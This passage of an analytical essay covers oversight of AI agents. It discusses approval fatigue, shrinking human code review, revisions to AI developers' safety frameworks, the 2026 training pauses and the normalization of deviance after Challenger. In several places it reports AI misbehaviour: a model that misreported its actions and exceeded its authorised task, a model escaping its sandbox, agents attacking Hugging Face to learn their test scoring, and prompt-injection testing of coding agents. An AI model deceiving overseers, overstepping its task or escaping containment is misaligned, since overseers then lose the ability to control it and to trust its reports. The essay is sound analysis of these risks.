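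By May, Anthropic was less confident about supervision by interruption, saying that it "too is fallible". Users have to be technical and attentive enough to notice an agent going off course, which gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups. Approval prompts are even less useful to people who can't read code. Anthropic did not expect office workers to judge technical commands, so it built Claude Cowork, its agent for them, around a fixed boundary. Most users of personal agents such as Muse and Dots aren't programmers either.

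### Watching machines that rarely fail

Psychologists who studied industrial automation had met this problem decades earlier. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about people who oversee automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate a job because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because if the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

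Even people who are able to check each action may not keep paying attention. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Operators were traditionally made to keep a written log to counter this, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone reviewing an AI's actions can likewise click "approve" without noticing what the action is.

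Operators also lose their skills. Someone who has only been watching may have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, while out of practice and with little idea of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running things by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Programmers who learned their trade before agents existed may now be in a similar position to those earlier operators.

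*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments and found that people become complacent about automation when they have several things to do and their manual tasks compete with it for attention. On this account, complacency comes from how people divide limited attention, which makes it hard to distinguish from sensible delegation. Programmers who turn to other work while an agent runs are using it as intended, but people monitor automation badly under those conditions.

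In 2026 Anthropic ran an experiment on this problem. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research firm, to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. It allowed six that the tester had refused.

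Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but it explains only a small part of the failure, because 17% is already very low. Most testers seem to have approved prompts without much thought from the beginning.

The experiment may underestimate how carefully people read approval prompts in real work. The testers had no projects or data of their own at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment could do harm. A programmer connected to a company's live database has more reason to read the prompt.

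Data from real use also favour auto mode, but by less. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also leaves out any harm that the safety systems did not flag.

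Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, tried prompt injection on coding agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Even with Claude's permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded, so the model itself provided nearly all of the protection. The approving model made a larger difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19% of attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and about 6% in Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

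This is good evidence that a classifier is safer than a typical user clicking through prompts. It doesn't show that a classifier is safer than a careful expert, and Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Bainbridge had also asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working properly. A user who never sees a prompt is unlikely to notice when the classifier approves an action it shouldn't have.

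### Checking the finished work

Approving each step matters less if somebody checks the result. In most software companies, a programmer submits a finished change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how this review held up at a medium-sized software company. The company's chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year.

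The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as Mosk did, but counted from the month each developer adopted AI. Their main estimate is an increase of about 1.5 times. The typical pull request also grew larger, so developers had not reached the target by splitting up their work.

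The share of the company's pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, and individual developers' shares did not rise after they adopted AI. Both should have risen if weaker checking had let a lot of bad code through. Developers also didn't follow AI-authored changes with bug fixes more often than with new features.

Meanwhile, people were checking less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Each human reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle and approved most of the extra ones without comment. The company had cut human review substantially with no visible jump in bad code, which is evidence in favour of the change.

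But reversals are a narrow measure of quality. A company reverses a change only after someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best fix. Security flaws can go unnoticed for years, as the one in OpenBSD did, and the last changes in the study had only just been made. With fewer people reading the code, faults may also be noticed less often, so reversals may become a less reliable measure of quality as that measure becomes more important.

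Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had risen 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code. Reversals per developer rose 1.4 times, but made up a smaller share of all pull requests. Counting reversals also misses service failures and code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly at a company they consider unusually well suited to AI.

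Reversals also can't show what an agent did while it was working. Its pull request may look perfect even if it copied a password to a public website or deleted a database along the way. Permission prompts exist largely to stop such actions, and reviewing the finished code can't replace them.

Other organisations are reading less too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. But human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes made with AI and 46% for other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests in open-source projects by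 people working with AI closed without explicit review.

Fewer comments could mean that the code has improved, that AI reviewers are catching the obvious faults first, or that people are skimming. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much people review and how closely, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of code that nobody reads any more.

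## Safety commitments written in advance

Deciding in advance which code changes may skip human review resembles, on a smaller scale, what AI developers had already tried with whole models. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first *safety framework*, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a developer's public statement of which capabilities would trigger which precautions. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024, although no law required any of the three.

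A company that writes a safety framework decides how careful to be before it has an expensive new model to release and a rival about to launch. It is hard to decide well under those pressures, and a company that has released several models without trouble may also have stopped expecting any. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its policy after two and a half years, called it a "forcing function" because staff would have to treat certain safeguards as conditions for launching or even training a model. The company also hoped that others would copy the policy, and that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments to act. It expected the later precautions to be too demanding for one company alone, and counted on having governments' help by then.

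The frameworks were vague in places, and some people defended this. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared them to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases to find its flaws. He thought research on AI risk might take decades to reach the standard of a mature industry. He advised critics to worry less about missing justifications and more about how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they resolved the questions they had left open.

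That advice conflicts with the aim of resisting pressure. A company that may rewrite a rule whenever it learns something can also rewrite it when the rule becomes hard to keep, and outsiders, who see only the new document, can't tell why it changed.

### The bioweapons threshold

Anthropic grouped its precautions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, inspired by the safety standards of biology laboratories. A model at ASL-2 might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably, and not in more detail than a web search would, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The stricter ASL-3 precautions applied to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon.

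Anthropic tested each new model for this ability. If a model had it, the company had to add classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and to protect the weights better against theft. If it could not do this immediately, it had to use a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing its release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the larger promise behind these steps, that Anthropic would pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

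The procedure delayed a launch in February 2025. Members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people create biological weapons. Competitors were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

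Three months later, testers found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices make biological weapons, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them.

In these cases the procedure worked roughly as intended, but the tests turned out to be its weak part. By 2026 Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that a model was safe. Passing did not prove that a model was dangerous either, because the tests were too easy. Anthropic supported a long trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished.

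When in doubt, Anthropic added the safeguards. It could do this because the ASL-3 safeguards already existed and the burden of using them was reasonable. It never had to find out whether it would stop developing a model if the necessary safeguards did not exist.

### How the wording changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their frameworks. The main changes were these:

| Change | Earlier commitment | Revised commitment |
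|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Define ASL-4 by the time a model reaches ASL-3 | No such deadline |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release, but possibly adjust the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards are not ready | Carry out its own plan whatever others do, and commit to stricter industry-wide standards only where it is confident that relevant rivals are meeting them |

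OpenAI justified its clause with an argument from marginal risk. A rival's reckless release would raise the risk to everyone, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm than before. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, then announce any adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

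These conditions make the clause stricter than it sounds when quoted alone. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and it would have to compare its safeguards with those of a competitor whose systems it cannot inspect. The revision also came days after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, linked that report to fears of a race towards powerful AI without proper safeguards.

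Coggins and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, examined the whole revised framework. They used a method from the study of technology and design that classifies whether an object demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action. For example, a locked door refuses entry, while a no-entry sign only discourages it.

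In Coggins and colleagues' analysis, OpenAI's framework requests that staff evaluate a small minority of the risks that researchers have catalogued. It encourages the release of systems with "medium" capabilities and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. They concluded that the framework guarantees no particular precaution.

Their method shows what OpenAI's own rules allow, but it can't show what the company will do. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development in 2026. If the rules permit almost anything, however, the credit for such a delay belongs to the people who ordered it, and their successors could decide otherwise without changing the rules.

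Anthropic's 2024 change attracted little notice until Claude Opus 4 came out. In 2023 the company had promised to define the next safety level before it reached the current one, so that it would never have to improvise. When Obsolete asked about this in May 2025, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The main list of versions on Anthropic's website did not mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that the policy still set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but these were only general, and the original promise had also covered tests to warn that a model was approaching them.

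### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February presents the larger change as the answer to a collective action problem, in which the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

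In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic also said that ambiguous tests made it hard to convince others that a threshold mattered, and that the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It added that one company might be unable to take the precautions needed for the most capable models. RAND, a research institute, had judged that security meant to withstand the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the policy's higher levels in a way that was easier to comply with, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

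The ambiguity of the tests is a poor reason for dropping the promise, since Anthropic was already handling it by adding safeguards when in doubt. Requirements that nobody can yet meet are a better reason, because a company that has promised to meet them must either break its word or stop until it can. But the 2023 promise was meant to make the company stop in exactly that situation.

The new policy separates the precautions Anthropic recommends for all developers from those it plans to take itself, and the two can differ widely. Its entry on automated research covers any model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan mostly lists work to do rather than a result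 to achieve: ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, tests of the model's behaviour and safeguards, and published reports that an outside expert reviews.

The company has also promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It will grade itself on the goals but does not treat them as binding. Outsiders should be able to see more than they could under the old policy, but will probably have less to hold the company to.

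Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some readers to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but argued that it never quite had been. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

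He is right about the text. But Anthropic had benefited from the impression that its promise was firm, which gave job applicants, customers and governments some of the reassurance a firm promise would. A company that corrects such an impression only when the promise becomes inconvenient has gained part of that trust without making a firm commitment in return.

Anthropic now revises the policy often. It lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. By Karnofsky's 2024 standard, frequent revision is a good sign. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish similar frameworks, which could make it harder for developers to back out of their commitments. However, Anthropic meets those requirements through a separate document. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that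 Anthropic had written one submission for the law and another "for real".

Mowshowitz also doubted how far published risk reports could restrain a company. He valued the existing reports, which often contain facts that are alarming or embarrassing for the developer. But he did not know how to specify a report that would be hard for a determined developer to game.

Anthropic's wider strategy is also in dispute, because the company warns about the dangers of advanced AI while competing to build it. Amodei defends this as a "race to the top", in which a leading company that adopts good practices prompts others to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best when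 the company is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds everyone up.

The frameworks are decent evidence for his idea, because competitors copied Anthropic's. Unfortunately, the same influence can spread a weaker framework. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards good practices and one towards superintelligence, and that its best practices are still far from adequate.

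### Promises that depend on a rival

The revisions made the promised precautions depend partly on what competitors do, whereas the earlier promises applied regardless. An example with invented numbers shows the difference.

Suppose that companies A and B have each finished a model and lack a safeguard that would take six months to build. If a company releases its model without the safeguard, there is a 10% chance that the model causes a disaster, whatever the other model does. With the safeguard, there is no danger. If both release now, the chance of at least one disaster is

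$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.9) = 0.19$$

or 19%. If only one does, it is 10%. Each company would most like to release alone and take the market. Failing that, it would rather both waited than both released, and it would least like to wait while the other sells.

If A promises to wait whatever B does, B releases at once to have the market to itself, and the risk is 10%. If A promises to wait only as long as B waits, B can no longer get ahead by releasing, because A will release too. This gives B a reason to wait, since it prefers that both wait rather than both release, and the risk falls to zero.

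But B may release anyway, perhaps because its managers think the danger is imaginary or don't believe that A will wait. A then releases as well, which raises the risk to 19%. An unconditional promise would have kept it at 10%. So a conditional promise works better than an unconditional one if the rival responds to it, but worse otherwise.

Anthropic goes further and argues that a company that waits alone could leave the world less safe than if it had not waited. In the example, that would require A's absence to raise the chance of disaster from B's model from 10% to more than 19%. This could happen if B became careless once it led the market, or if A lost the income that pays for safety research from which both benefit. Anthropic describes these effects but does not estimate them, and the safety argument for dropping an unconditional promise depends on how large they are.

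The example treats the two disasters as independent. That suits accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, where every careless developer adds to the chance of disaster. It suits misuse less well, because a terrorist who can get instructions for a weapon from B's model has little need of A's. Once B has released its model, A's release adds much less than another 10%. OpenAI's clause is therefore easier to defend for safeguards against misuse than for precautions against a model acting on its own.

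With more than two companies, a conditional promise may never apply. If company A promises to wait only if every other company waits, any one of them can release A from its promise by refusing. An earlier Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls describing it as one "that never has to be kept". The February policy is looser because it refers to "relevant" developers, but Anthropic decides which ones are relevant and what would make it confident about them.

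A must also be able to tell whether B is waiting. If A wrongly believes that B has gone ahead, A will release, and B will follow. In 2026, OpenAI's leaders faced the problem of acting without this knowledge.

### Halts and delays in autumn 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model deceived people more often than its predecessor, sometimes giving an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

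Stopping was awkward for OpenAI because its annual developer conference was about to begin and Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day. OpenAI planned to train the shelved model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

The halt shows that a developer was willing to hold back a nearly finished product while its main rival was selling a new one, but it is weaker evidence that written thresholds work. Frameworks focus mainly on what a model can do, whereas the reported problem with GPT-6.1 was how it behaved. OpenAI also had some commercial reason to halt, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The company was also under outside pressure. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new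 models without external checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week.

OpenAI had also interrupted the training of its most advanced models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported this on 18 August, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, date the pause to September. They later said that it had hurt the company competitively. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they gave this as a reason for common standards. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they described how hard it is to choose caution without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. They proposed shared thresholds, the first of which would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model.

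In September, Amodei (2026) reached a similar position by different reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach people much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, models were capable enough to learn from, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then negotiate with authoritarian ones.

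Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Critics noticed that this was the only part of the plan it would do alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that being watched is not the same as slowing down, and that the parts of the plan that would slow anything down depended on others. Those parts depended partly on the government, because competitors who agree to limit their progress may break antitrust law without an exemption.

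Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, partly answered the objection. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, though it could use the model for safety work immediately. None of these measures depended on what competitors did. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

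Anthropic also described how it was using the time. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was running its most sensitive models on separate, highly restricted computers and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

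The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thought this slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic delayed one training run and continued the rest of its research.

The waiting period looks more important. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. The group estimated that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half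 to five months. All these figures come from a model of how AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. The figures also measure only delay, and six weeks of work on protecting the model weights could be worthwhile even if it didn't delay any dangerous capability.

Sceptics asked whether the sacrifice was real. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose almost 16% on the day the essay appeared, so investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors reacted to the essay.

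Tech Trenches' more serious complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or could see the new one, and that Anthropic alone would decide when it was ready. A rival considering whether to slow down in return would face the same problem. The outside evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, and Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment about pace. OpenAI has promised to admit them too. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has yet given them the same access as an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

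## How a run without accidents comes to count as proof of safety

AI developers wrote their safety frameworks partly to guard against the confidence that builds up after several releases without trouble. The best-documented case of such confidence ending in disaster is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. In a 1996 book on the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process she called the *normalization of deviance*, in which a departure from a safety standard becomes the accepted standard because nothing has gone wrong.

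### The seals on the boosters

Two solid-fuel rockets, called boosters, helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed the joints with rubber rings, called O-rings, to stop hot gas from escaping. The design assumed that the gas would not damage the rings, but engineers kept finding damage when the boosters came back. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an introduction to research on how organisations slide towards accidents, reports damage on 14 of the 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster. On the next flight, a joint failed and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

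Vaughan had expected a story of misconduct. From the official report, it looked as if managers had known about the flaw and gambled anyway, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After reading the original records, Vaughan concluded that the cause was mistake, not misconduct. NASA had a procedure for deciding whether to fly with a known problem, and its staff followed it:

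1. A booster returned with damage that the design had not predicted.
2. Engineers formally recorded the damage as a possible danger.
3. They reviewed the evidence, worked out a likely cause and often made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty to the joint.
4. Officials accepted the remaining risk and approved the next flight.
5. The shuttle flew and came home safely.

When another ring came back damaged, the reviewers compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed none. Each time, they accepted only slightly more than before, so nobody ever had to approve the whole change from the first standard to the final one.

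In *System Effects*, a later chapter on the shuttle accidents, Vaughan explains why the warnings did not alarm people who were looking for them. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because the damage came from circumstances so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Others became routine, and engineers took a familiar pattern of damage as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Every mission also produced faults in many parts, so one more did not stand out.

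NASA stopped flights for plainly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but its schedule left no time for a thorough study of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. A four-level review before each launch should have caught the drift, but the senior reviewers relied on the analysis of the engineers below them, who had already judged the rings safe. Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way NASA's division of work obscured how serious the problem was, even though nobody hid it and everyone at the agency knew its history.

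The night before *Challenger* launched, Morton Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). They didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, and their own managers overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C). According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), years of schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to establish that a flight was safe, but now they had to prove that it wasn't.

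### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote a separate appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He had found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

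One argument for flying with damaged rings was that the gas had burned through only a third of a ring's radius, while in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed for, the bridge has no safety factor at all, even though it is still standing. The rings were not supposed to erode, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

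Feynman found the same drift in a rule about the turbine blades in the engines' fuel pumps. NASA had originally approved a part for a given running time only if two samples had each run for twice as long without failing. Cracks then appeared in some blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Feynman thought the spirit of the rule called for a limit of half the time the shortest-lived sample had lasted, but NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. It also stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only complete breaks, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that cracked blades might be safe for the length of a mission, but he doubted that anyone knew.

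Feynman wrote that the managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for their own benefit or for outsiders', while Vaughan thinks they sincerely believed that flying was safe. If Feynman is right, better managers might have prevented the accident. Vaughan's account is more troubling because honest and competent people who followed the same procedure could also have decided to fly.

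### What 24 safe flights can establish

Suppose that every flight carries the same chance $p$ of disaster and that one flight's result doesn't affect another's. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then $(1-p)^{24}$. A common convention is to rule out any value of $p$ that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{24} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.117$$

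At 95% confidence, 24 safe flights are still consistent with an accident risk of up to about 12% per flight. The true risk could be far lower, but the flights alone can't establish that.

The space shuttle's first 24 safe flights do little to settle the dispute between NASA's engineers and its managers over the risk of a disaster. If the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there is about a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. If it is 1 in 100,000, as the managers claimed, 24 safe flights are almost certain. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should end up only 56% confident in the managers' figure. To support that figure at 95% confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights, or one a day for some 820 years. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, it had flown 135 times, with two disasters, or about one for every 68 flights.

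Counting only successes and failures also ignores the evidence from the damaged rings. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* warns that a programme with many near misses can look more reliable on such a count than a healthy one with a single freak failure. One way to use the evidence is to treat the 14 flights with ring damage as 14 trials of whether damage leads to disaster. By the same method, 14 damaged flights without a disaster are still consistent with a 19% chance of disaster the next time a ring is damaged.

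Even these limits hold only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones. *Challenger* last launched at a lower temperature than any the engineers had data for, so past flights were a poor guide to that launch.

### Near misses that feel like successes

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a mission that escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. Both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed.

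In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure, though a lower estimate might have been reasonable. An organisation could therefore have an accurate estimate of a risk on file while its managers act as though the risk had shrunk.

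Pilots make similar judgments. In a study reported in PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, pilots rated the decisions of fictional colleagues who had all taken off into the same conditions. The pilots gave lower ratings to those who crashed, but rated those who had a close call much like those whose flights were uneventful.

How people interpret the escape also matters. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate a danger and take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. According to the risk communication writer Peter Sandman (2015), in *Warning, or False Alarm*, people who hear that good work prevented an accident take far fewer precautions afterwards. People who hear that luck prevented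 it take about as many as people who never heard of the event, so on this evidence even an honest account of a lucky escape doesn't make people more careful.

Sandman also defends the relaxed reaction. A safety specialist may know that a certain mistake leads to an accident one time in fifty, so every near miss is a reminder of a known danger. Someone who doesn't know the ratio can reasonably take a hundred harmless mistakes as evidence that accidents are rare. He adds that investigators nearly always find near misses before an accident because they look for them, and that nobody catalogues the near misses that weren't followed by an accident.

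His argument is sound when the near misses are numerous and alike, but it is less helpful when there have been only a few, as the calculation for 14 damaged flights illustrates. The experiments are also limited, because people were judging short descriptions of events, whereas an organisation has time to investigate. Leaders may affect whether an organisation recognises near misses. A study of NASA that Peter Madsen co-wrote found that the agency recognised them more often when its leaders stressed safety over other goals such as efficiency, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

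AI developers could describe the escapes of 2026 as evidence of safety or as luck. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in only about one test run in 23,500, but the company had taken about three months to find the earliest. In its account of Gemini, Google credits the model's good behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently didn't tamper with the models that the site's users download. But the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, so they may have had no reason to tamper, in which case the users were lucky.

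### Why a clean record is worth less for AI

A record without accidents can be strong evidence about ordinary harm. If a model has held three million conversations without causing a certain kind of harm, and somebody would have noticed any case, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million conversations. It is hard to ensure that somebody would notice, but a popular model can reach three million conversations quickly.

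The same conversations are poor evidence about a disaster that requires an ability the model doesn't have. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, was far better at writing exploits than Claude Opus 4.6. Harmless use of Opus 4.6, however widespread, could not have shown what would happen if anyone could use Mythos Preview. For this kind of danger, each new model is closer to one trial than to millions, and the trials are hard to compare because the models differ.

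Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $h$ be the expected number of disasters from the first release, and suppose that this number grows by a factor $g$ with each new model. The chance of getting through $n$ releases without a disaster is

$$e^{-h(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{n-1})}$$

We again rule out any $h$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. If $g = 1$, every model is equally dangerous, and 24 safe releases are consistent with a risk of up to 12% for the next, the same as for the shuttle. If the danger grows by 10% with each model, the limit rises to 28%. If it doubles with each model, the limit is 95%. The record then puts almost no limit on the risk because the next model is slightly more dangerous than all its predecessors combined.

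Nobody knows the value of $g$, and it could be less than one, because safeguards improve and engineers learn from faults. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the shuttle's main engines, 13 of them in the first half. But NASA reduced the failures by testing and repairing the same design for years, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. They carry over some safeguards and lessons about misuse, but a new model may have abilities that the old safeguards were never tested on.

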